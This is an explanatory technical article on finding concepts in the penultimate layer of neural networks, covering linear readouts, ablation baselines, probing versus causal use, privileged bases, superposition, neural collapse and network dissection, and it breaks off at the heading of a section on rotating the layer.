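# Concept representations in the penultimate layer of neural networks

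## What the penultimate layer is and what counts as finding a concept in it

The penultimate layer of a neural network is the last set of internal values the network computes before a linear step turns them into its output. For an image classifier, the output is a score for each class, such as "wolf" or "husky". For a language model, it is a score for each possible next word, and for some models of patient survival, it is a single number for the patient's risk. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, have long asked whether individual parts of this layer stand for things people can name, such as snow, a crosswalk or heart failure, and whether those parts drive the output.

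The penultimate layer is appealing partly because information the network extracts from a photograph or a patient record can affect the output only through this layer's values, and the remaining arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

### The linear readout

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes each sum through a nonlinear function. In image classifiers this is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Each position in the list of activations is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

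Write h for the activations of the penultimate layer. The output step is then

z = Wh + b

where W is a table of readout weights with one row per class, b holds one constant per class, and z holds the logits, the raw class scores. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The same formula appears in *Fix your classifier* (2018), with h under the name "last hidden layer". Written out for a single class k, it is

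zₖ = Wₖ₁h₁ + Wₖ₂h₂ + … + bₖ

Each product Wₖᵢhᵢ is the contribution of unit i to the logit of class k. The logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, and no unit's contribution depends on any other unit's activation. The effects of units in earlier layers can't be separated this way, because they pass through further nonlinear steps before reaching the output.

### What h is in four kinds of network

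*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced an image classifier called the residual network, or ResNet. Its last convolutional layer applies a set of learned pattern detectors, or channels, at every position in the image, which gives a 7 × 7 grid of values per channel. The network averages each grid to one number, and a single linear layer uses the averages to score 1,000 classes. The averages make up h, which has 512 values in the 18- and 34-layer versions and 2,048 in the deeper ones. None is negative, because a ReLU comes just before the averaging.

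*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. In VGG, h is the output of the second of these layers. The last convolutional layer's output passes through two fully connected layers, each with its own weights and ReLU, to produce h, so multiplying the last convolutional channels by the readout weights does not give their contributions to the network's output.

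A transformer keeps a separate vector for each piece of its input and mixes information between these vectors through attention. Image transformers cut the picture into patches and add one extra vector, the CLS token, whose final state the readout uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained such a model to count shapes. Its h consists only of the final CLS vector, which has 768 values. In a language model, h is the final vector at the current position in the text, and W has a row for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

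Survival models can be smaller. *DeepSurv* (2016) introduced a network of the same name that extends a standard statistical model, the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which an event such as death occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* (2023) gives the formula, here with λ for the hazard:

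λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(f(x))

The baseline λ₀ is the same for all patients, and f(x) is the network's only output. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses a version with two hidden layers of 32 units and a linear output node, so h has 32 values and W has one row. A contribution of 0.69 to the risk score doubles the hazard, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The constant b drops out of training because the loss compares each patient who died with those still under observation at that moment, and a number added to everyone's score cancels. A contribution in this kind of model is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other patients.

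The name a paper gives a layer doesn't reliably identify which vector it studied. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) defines concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to examples with and without a concept, at a network's "final convolutional layer". In a ResNet, averaging that layer's output gives h, but in VGG it is a different layer from h, with different contents. It is safer to check whether a single linear map takes the vector to the output. If it does not, none of the arithmetic below applies.

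### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three units that are already known to respond to fur, snow and water. A photograph produces activations of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The constants in b are zero.

| | Fur | Snow | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| Readout weight, wolf | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Readout weight, husky | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| Contribution to wolf | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
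| Contribution to husky | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Wolf minus husky | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Wolf wins by 2.7 to 2.1. With only two classes, softmax converts the margin of 0.6 into a probability of about 65% for wolf.

Fur adds 1.2 to the wolf logit, so a list of the units that contribute most to "wolf" would include it. But fur adds 1.8 to the husky logit, so its net effect is to favour husky. Only the last row of the table explains the decision, because softmax depends on the differences between logits, and adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. So, as Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, adding any single vector to every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we subtract 1.0 from both snow weights, snow contributes nothing to wolf and −1.2 to husky, but the classifier's probabilities stay the same on every image. The contributions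 to a single logit are therefore partly arbitrary. With 1,000 classes there are many possible differences, and the usual choice is to compare a class with its nearest rival or with the average of all classes.

### Switching a unit off

The standard way to test whether a unit matters is ablation, which means replacing its activation with another value and seeing how the output changes. Li and Janson (2024) describe the common choices of value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input drawn at random.

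The choice can decide the answer. Set snow to zero in the example and wolf falls to 1.2 while husky falls to 1.8, so the label flips. Set snow to an average of 0.9 instead and wolf gets 2.1 against husky's 1.98. The label stays, though the probability of wolf drops to about 53%. (The break-even value is 0.75.)

Now suppose the average of 0.9 arises because the snow unit is at 0 on 70% of photographs and at 3.0 on the other 30%. Resampling then flips the label on 70% of the draws, even though the average margin over all draws is still 0.12, as under mean ablation. In general, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many insertions. Resampling also uses only values that the network produces, whereas no photograph in this example gives the mean value of 0.9.

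None of these baselines is automatically neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no general reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. Zero is easier to justify for a ReLU unit, which outputs zero when its pattern is absent, but it can still be the milder test. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their mean activation did more damage to their image networks than setting them to zero, so they used zero.

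Li and Janson split the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is harm from the replacement value itself. That value may suggest a different input or clash with what other components carry. To isolate deletion, they searched for the replacement constant that does the least harm. They found that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. On a test of pronoun-like name completion in the language model GPT-2 small, the median component's importance under that constant was only 11% of its importance under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling.

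Those components sat in the middle of a deep network, where a strange value can disrupt everything downstream. Later parts of a language model can also partly compensate for an ablated component, an effect known as self-repair. Neither happens at the penultimate layer, because only the linear output layer follows it. Replacing hᵢ with a baseline value a changes the margin between two classes by exactly their weight difference for unit i times (a − hᵢ). Ablation methods at this layer therefore disagree only because they use different baselines, so stating the baseline is enough to specify the method.

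### From the concept to the unit, and from the unit to the output

For the 'claim "The classifier called this a wolf because of the snow" to be true, snow in the photograph has to change the unit's activation, and that activation has to change the output. Lee and colleagues sort causal studies of single neurons by which of these effects they test. Some researchers alter the input and measure the neuron's response, while others alter the neuron and measure the output. In one study of text models that Lee and colleagues describe, experimenters removed a word from a phrase and measured how much a neuron's activation changed. In another, experimenters suppressed or doubled a neuron's activation and recorded whether the model still completed a fact correctly.

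At the penultimate layer, the readout weights give the exact link from a unit to the output, so establishing it takes hardly any experiment. The readout weights don't give the link from a concept to the unit, which runs through the entire network and which the worked example assumed. A unit that fires on snowy photographs may be responding to white areas, brightness or winter light, because a set of example images fits many concepts at once. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a unit that seems to detect aeroplanes but may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz proposes combining several methods and using synthetic images, where the experimenter controls what varies.

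Testing the link requires editing inputs, for instance by replacing the snow behind the animal with grass. The edit will usually change the activation of more than one unit. Say it lowers the snow unit from 1.5 to 0.3 and, because the dog's outline is now clearer, raises the fur unit from 2.0 to 2.2. The margin becomes −0.3 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.42, and husky wins. Zeroing the snow unit gave −0.6. Both results are correct, but zeroing the unit tests how much the decision depends on that unit, while editing the image tests how much it depends on snow.

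*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such questions on three levels from causal inference. An association means that snow and the unit's activity are correlated in the data. An intervention shows what happens, on average over some set of inputs, when someone changes the unit. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether this photograph would have got another label if the snow had been absent. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. In the penultimate layer, unusually, the counterfactual about the unit can be computed by subtraction, but the counterfactual about the snow is no easier to answer, because someone still has to decide what the same photograph would look like without snow.

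### Decodable, selective, used

A concept can be present in the layer in several senses, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. Success on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network's output depends on it. At the penultimate layer, we can calculate exactly when a decodable concept has no effect on a decision. The wolf-minus-husky weights are (−0.3, 0.8, −0.2), so moving h in the direction (8, 3, 0), which adds fur and snow in the ratio eight to three, changes the margin by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. If the animal's distance from the camera shifted h along that line, a probe could recover the distance perfectly even though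 it had no effect on the choice between wolf and husky.

This idle space is large in real networks. A ResNet with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes has at most 999 independent differences between logits, so at least 1,049 dimensions of h do not affect the probabilities. The same is true of at least 759 of the 768 dimensions in the counting transformer, which has ten classes, and 31 of the 32 in the heart-failure network, which has one output. Training for accuracy does not directly constrain what these dimensions contain, as *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows, but a probe has access to all of them.

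Huang and Chang compared what probes can read with what affects the output in their counting model, which distinguishes images with one to ten black shapes. They trained probes for the count on different vectors at each layer. They also used activation patching, which copies a vector from the run on one image into the run on another and checks whether the predicted count follows. In the final layers, probes on the vectors of image patches containing an object read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors changed nothing. In the middle layers, copying object patch vectors could flip the prediction, although probes recovered little from them. Probes on the CLS vector passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but that vector determined the output only near the end. This is one small model on artificial images, and in the very last layer copying patch vectors has no effect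 by design, because the readout uses only the CLS vector. Still, someone who found the count by probing the final patch vectors would have been wrong to conclude that the answer came from them.

A probe on a language model can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which each word gets a random label. (Probing researchers call a probe that passes this check "selective", a sense unrelated to selective units.) A probe may also have learned some other property that accompanied the concept in its training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because a different kind of probe might have succeeded.

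A unit's selectivity is how far it responds to one thing and not to others. To measure selectivity for classes, Morcos and colleagues took a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, subtracted its average activation on all the other classes, and divided the result by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 1.8 on wolves and 0.6 on everything else scores (1.8 − 0.6) / (1.8 + 0.6) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

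They then ablated units and compared the damage with the selectivity scores. The correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 in a small digit classifier. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. These results cover several layers and concern selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as snow. At the penultimate layer, the formula shows how such a mismatch can arise. A unit may respond only to snow, but if its readout weights are nearly equal for all classes, its contributions nearly cancel when the class scores are compared.

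A network uses a concept if changing whatever carries it changes the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat use as a separate step in any explanation, to be shown by removing or altering the information and checking what follows. They also distinguish selectivity from causal contribution. Ablating single units can miss use. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) list redundancy, where several units carry the same concept, among the limits of reading concepts off individual units. If two units each supplied half of the snow contribution in the example, zeroing either one would leave an exact tie, and an experimenter might report that neither unit decides the label. Contributions add at this layer, so the experimenter can easily avoid this mistake by summing them over the group.

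### Which axes are the real ones

So far the units have served as the natural pieces of h. The output gives no warrant for that. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning any mixing of the units that one can undo. Then

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

A network with activations Ah and readout weights WA⁻¹ gives the same logits on every input as one with activations h and weights W. For example, the fur and snow units can be replaced by their sum and their difference. The photograph's activations are then 3.5 and 0.5, the wolf weights are 0.8 and −0.2, and the husky weights are 0.55 and 0.35. The logits are still 2.7 for wolf and 2.1 for husky. But neither new unit is a snow unit, and ablating one removes some fur along with some snow.

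Lee and Kondor proved a converse. If two networks give identical logits, their penultimate vectors differ by exactly one such invertible matrix, provided the activations span the whole space and the readout weights ignore no direction in it. The second condition requires at least as many outputs as units. Language models can meet it because they have large vocabularies, but a ResNet with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes cannot, so its penultimate vectors can vary in even more ways without changing the logits. Earlier work had reached similar conclusions about training. Roeder and colleagues, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), showed that a broad family of models learns representations that are fixed up to a linear map, given unlimited data and computing power. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) states that perfect training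 would give the same penultimate representation every time, up to an unknown linear transformation.

If a linear probe can decode snow in one version of the network, it can do so in every version. But the claim "unit 7 is the snow unit" may be true in one version and false in another that behaves identically, so it needs evidence other than the network's output.

Any such support comes from how the network computes h. ReLU acts on each unit separately, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the unit axes a privileged basis when an operation of this kind singles them out. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes the same effect as a broken rotational symmetry. In the example, fur minus snow is negative on any photograph with more snow than fur. A ReLU layer cannot output a negative number, so it rules out that mixture, though not the sum of fur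 and snow.

Zhou and Klindt found conditions under which the best solution gives each unit one hidden variable. They assume that the data come from a fixed number of these variables, each non-negative and usually small, and that the layer has exactly one unit per variable. They also hold the variation of the activations fixed and penalise large activations, which ordinary weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may approximate. Intuitively, a unit that adds fur and snow is active whenever either is present, so for the same amount of variation it has a higher average activation than a unit for one of them and is penalised more. In simulations with ten random starts, ReLU units slowly settled on single variables, while units without ReLU stayed mixed. Allowing the hidden variables to take negative values removed much of the alignment. The biggest gap, which they concede, is that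 nobody knows whether photographs or patient records have a true list of hidden variables behind them.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts match each other better unit by unit than they do after one network's axes are rotated, which suggests that the axes are not arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating a layer's activations did about as much harm as leaving the layers up to that point untrained, so the axes matter within a network. But except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well unit by unit than two untrained ones did. The units of a given ReLU network are therefore probably worth examining, but another network's units may not correspond to them.

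The argument is also weaker for networks other than ReLU classifiers. A transformer's running vector has no unit-by-unit nonlinearity, and Elhage and colleagues cite it as an example of a space without privileged axes. Some image models learn without labels by comparing pairs of pictures, using a loss that depends only on how similar two vectors are. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) shows that, for these models, any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. In such networks there is less reason to look at single units and more reason to look at directions, which are weighted combinations of units (a single unit is the case where only one weight is nonzero).

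### More concepts than units

Even where the axes are privileged, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. An n-dimensional space can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with each other. If each feature is rarely active, two are seldom active at the same time, and the gain in capacity can outweigh the interference.

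Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They cautioned that it is uncertain whether this result extends to real networks, and researchers dispute how much superposition there is in the last layer of image classifiers.

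A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often many times larger than the number of units. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept even where units represent several. Zhou and Klindt argue on theoretical grounds that a sparse decomposition can recover hidden variables if few are active at once and the network's compression keeps different combinations of them distinguishable. In their simulations, the match between recovered and true variables was about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, when a single variable was active at a time, and it fell notably as more became active together. Joshi and colleagues also stress that training finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations sparsely, but does not guarantee that the set is unique.

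If the autoencoder assigns strength a to a dictionary direction d, that direction adds a times Wₖ·d to the logit of class k, just as a unit adds its activation times its weight. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also passes through the readout weights, so a full account of a decision has to include its contribution.

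## How training pulls each class together in the layer (neural collapse)

Training for accuracy does not directly limit what the idle dimensions of the penultimate layer contain, but long training may empty them. Training of image networks often continues after they classify every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 100%. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this stage in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and found that the vectors of each class draw together around a single point, an effect they named neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the layer would record only which class an image belongs to, with no separate information about whether the image contains snow.

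### Four properties

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional classifier, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven standard image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each dataset had the same number of training images in every class. For each pairing of architecture and dataset, they tried 25 learning rates, or 10 on ImageNet, and kept the network with the lowest final test error. They trained 480 networks in all, each for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data). They counted the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because wrong labels can keep a network from reaching 100%.

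Let μₖ be the average of h over the training images of class k, μ the average over all training images, and K the number of classes. As training continued past zero error, the networks moved towards four properties:

1. Variability collapse (NC1). The scatter of h around its class mean vanishes. In symbols, Σ_W → 0, where Σ_W is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ. The quantity they tracked was tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, which compares this scatter with Σ_B, the scatter of the class means around μ. (The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to division for such matrices.)
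2. Equal spacing (NC2). The centred means μₖ − μ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1). No wider angle is possible for all pairs at once. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron.
3. Alignment with the readout (NC3). Each class's readout weights come to point along its centred mean: W/‖W‖ → M/‖M‖, where row k of M is μₖ − μ.
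4. Nearest mean (NC4). The class with the highest logit becomes the class whose mean is closest to h: argmaxₖ (Wₖ·h + bₖ) → argminₖ ‖h − μₖ‖.

An average cosine of −1/(K − 1) between centred class means is not enough to confirm the second property. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that centred means of equal length always have this average, however they are arranged. The evidence from Papyan and colleagues still holds because they also measured how much the cosines vary from pair to pair, and that variation shrank during training.

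In 18 of the 21 pairings, test accuracy was higher at the last epoch of training than at the first epoch with zero training error. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for both the ResNet and the DenseNet, with the DenseNet dropping from 65.0% to 62.4%.

### A collapsed layer with three classes

Take a classifier for wolves, huskies and ducks with three ReLU units, and suppose that it has collapsed completely.

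| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wolf | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Every husky | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Every duck | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf, centred | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Husky, centred | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Duck, centred | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Each centred mean has length √6, and any two have a dot product of −3, so the cosine is −3/6 = −1/2, as NC2 requires for three classes. The centred means add up to zero, so the duck's is minus the sum of the other two, and all three lie in a plane. In general, K centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions. In a fully collapsed ResNet with ten classes and 2,048 units in this layer, they would span nine dimensions.

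If the readout weights equal the centred means, every wolf gets logits of 6, −3 and −3, whether it stands in snow or on grass. Suppose snow appears in 90% of the wolf photographs, 20% of the husky photographs and 10% of the duck photographs, with the same number of photographs in each class. A probe that answers "snow" for wolves and "no snow" otherwise is right 87% of the time. Unit 1 fires on three-quarters of all snowy pictures, so a researcher who looked through examples might well label it a snow unit. Yet the layer holds no information about snow beyond what the class implies. Testing the probe within one class would show this, because there it can only give the same answer every time.

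A probe for a concept that follows from the class, such as "mammal", would be perfect here because units 1 and 2 add up to 3 for wolves and huskies and to 0 for ducks. But a probe for "wolf or duck" would also be perfect. When the class means form a simplex, a linear probe can separate any group of classes from the rest, so its success is no evidence that the network treats the group as a concept.

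The example gives each class its own unit, which NC1 to NC4 do not require, though ReLU networks do seem to tend in that direction. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four small-image datasets, with ten random starts each. After training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were silent (output zero) for every training image of a typical class. Most of these units were active for other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, nearly every unit in the layer was silent for some classes and active for others. Such a unit can easily be mistaken for a concept detector. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto don't claim that collapse causes units to go silent, since ReLU units can also become inactive for other reasons and 14% to 21% were already silent for a typical class before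 training.

### What survives inside a class

In real networks, the scatter within each class shrinks but doesn't reach zero, and what remains isn't necessarily noise. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplane with dog and cat with ship, and training a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. Complete collapse would map all aeroplane and dog images to the same point.

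By the usual measures, the network collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster, images of the same original class were still closer together than images of different ones. These finer clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs. To see how much of the original labelling was recoverable, Yang and colleagues compressed the vectors of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and used a clustering algorithm to split each class into two groups. This step required knowing that each merged class had two parts. They then trained a linear probe on h to predict the ten groups. On the CIFAR-10 test images, under the best matching of groups to class names, the probe reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

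They also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each class into two labels. Early in training, the vectors formed ten clusters instead of twenty. Even at the end, the two halves of a class were closer to each other than to other classes, so the equal spacing of NC2 was also imperfect.

Most concepts of interest, however, are subtler than the difference between an aeroplane and a dog. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 using the 20 official groups of five similar classes as labels. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, though both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When they grouped the 100 classes at random, the network kept the original classes much further apart. A difference therefore seems more likely to survive training if it is visually large, so a slight change in a medical image may be lost.

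The result also depends on the architecture. A DenseNet gave similar results to the ResNet, but a VGG network showed no trace of the original classes within the merged ones, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

The network also may not use the structure that survives. Suppose wolves in snow activate unit 1 at 3.01 and wolves on grass activate it at 2.99. A probe with its threshold at 3.00 detects snow perfectly, but snow accounts for only 0.06 of wolf's margin of about 9 over husky. Likewise, the merged-class results give no reason to think that the difference between aeroplane and dog affects the output, which was the same label for both.

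These results concern training images, but a search for concepts often uses new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the training vectors collapsed but the test vectors did not. New images therefore give concept researchers more variation to work with than training images do. This is compatible with Papyan and colleagues' finding that their networks increasingly assigned test images to the class with the nearest training mean, because a vector can be closer to one mean than to the others and still be far from it. Hui and colleagues also found settings in which more collapse made the layer less useful for a new task, as one would expect if collapse discards detail.

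### Earlier layers and larger models

Using an earlier layer only partly avoids the collapse. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks, the NC1 ratio fell as training continued at all six hidden layers, and it was lower in deeper layers. At the last hidden layer, it fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. The networks were plain and trained for 300 epochs with a squared-error loss, which they chose partly because it encourages collapse.

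Collapse may never occur under more ordinary conditions. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that in fully connected networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the scatter within classes still exceeded the scatter between them at most widths and depths after 80 epochs. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues started from pretrained networks, as many practitioners do, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT-Base, a text transformer, on two text datasets. The NC1 ratio did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of steps, and its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

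The ResNet measurements used image vectors with 100,352 values (2,048 × 7 × 7), the size of the whole grid before the averaging that produces h. Averaging removes differences in where things appear in the picture, so h may have been more collapsed than the measured vectors.

Language models are further from collapse. If each possible next word is a class, its members are all the passages that word can follow. Abrahao measured 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, late in the network. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next word, and in the other, GPT-2 XL, it was 69%. Model size made no consistent difference. Abrahao argues that this variance is stored information rather than unfinished collapse. Where the choice between related words depends on the context, vectors for different contexts have to stay apart, and Abrahao proves a minimum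 spread for the simplest case, a category of two words.

### When the output is a single number

Many prognostic models predict a quantity, so their vectors have no classes to collapse into. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when a network learns to predict n continuous targets under squared error. The vectors h fall into the n-dimensional subspace that contains most of their variation (NRC1), which is also the subspace that the n rows of W span (NRC2). The lengths of those rows and the angles between them come to depend on Σ, the covariance matrix of the targets. WWᵀ becomes proportional to Σ^(1/2) − γ^(1/2)I, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a constant (NRC3).

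With one target, W is a single row w and the subspace is a line. To explain this, Andriopoulos and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can choose each h freely but pays a penalty for large activations and weights. Its best solution is

h = a(y − ȳ)w

where y is the target, ȳ its average and a a positive constant. The reason is simple. Any part of h at right angles to w leaves the prediction unchanged but adds to the penalty, so training removes it.

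They found the predicted geometry in all six of their datasets. Two of these had a single target: driving speed, predicted from 600,000 simulated camera images with a ResNet-18, and age, predicted from about 25,000 photographs of faces with a ResNet-34. Collapse occurred only with weight decay, but a small amount was enough. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in layers below the last, including in the age network. In their driving experiments, networks with too little weight decay to collapse still reached low training and test error.

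Full collapse would lose more information in a prognostic model with one risk score than in a classifier with many classes, because all patients would lie on one line in order of risk. Any unit that varied would rank them by risk, in ascending or descending order, and two patients with equal scores would have identical vectors even if one had heart failure and the other had cancer. A probe could detect heart failure only to the extent that it is associated with risk, so a fair test has to compare the probe with one given only the risk score. Switching to a classifier of death against survival doesn't help, because two classes also leave only one dimension. Graded outcomes such as mild, moderate and severe disability probably wouldn't help either. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that in ordinal regression, which predicts ranked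 categories, the class means fall on one line in rank order.

Researchers have tested this only in part, in single-target experiments on ages and speeds under squared error. Survival networks such as the one in *Deep Orthogonal Fusion* (2021), whose last layer is a single unit, use the Cox loss, and no study appears to have measured collapse under it. The argument about right angles should still apply, since the Cox loss also depends on h only through the score, but the formula for positions along the line does not, because patients have no target value y under this loss. Even for ages and speeds, the experiments measured only how much variation lies off the line and did not test whether anyone could read a concept from it. Aeroplanes and dogs could still be told apart using a remainder that looked negligible, and the same might be true of heart failure.

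## Scene classifiers whose object-detecting units were switched off

Scene classifiers are useful for studying learned concepts because their training labels name only the scene. A network trained to recognise ski resorts gets no label for snow, so a unit that responds to snow must have developed that response because it helped the network recognise scenes. In the best-known study, researchers found such units in a scene classifier and switched them off to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise. Before that, researchers disagreed about whether single units had any special meaning.

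### Single units against random directions

The usual way to interpret a unit is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also did this for random directions. Let φ(x) be a late layer's activations for image x. For unit i, they took the held-out images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product is the unit's activation. They then replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the units. They tested AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and a network trained on MNIST digits.

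The images that most strongly activated a random direction looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated a single unit. In the digit network, one unit responded most to a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction responded most to a rounded stroke at the upper right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

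Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye, from a short row of images per direction, and gave no score for comparing the coherence of different sets. Top images will also look alike in any layer where classes cluster. In the collapsed layer described earlier, wolves sit at (3, 0, 0), huskies at (0, 3, 0) and ducks at (0, 0, 3). Along the arbitrary direction (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), ducks score 2.4, wolves 1.5 and huskies −0.6, so the top images are all ducks. A viewer would call this a duck direction, although wolves activate it more than half as strongly as ducks do. Szegedy and colleagues conceded that their analysis does not explain how the layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

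### How network dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a measurement. They treated each convolutional unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in a picture, and scored it on images with labelled regions for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The method has five steps:

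1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is its activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked region with the labelled region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that lies in both regions divided by the area that lies in at least one, with areas summed over the dataset.
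5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is more lenient than it may sound. Suppose snow covers 2% of all pixels. The unit marks 0.5%, so it scores only 0.5/2 = 0.25 even if everything it marks is snow. To reach 0.04, about 19% of the marked area has to be snow, against 2% by chance. A unit could therefore count as a "snow detector" even if about four-fifths of the area it marks is not snow. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

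Human raters also checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. They accepted an existing human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the labels from network dissection. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, the second group accepted only 37% of the dissection labels.

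### Rotating the layer

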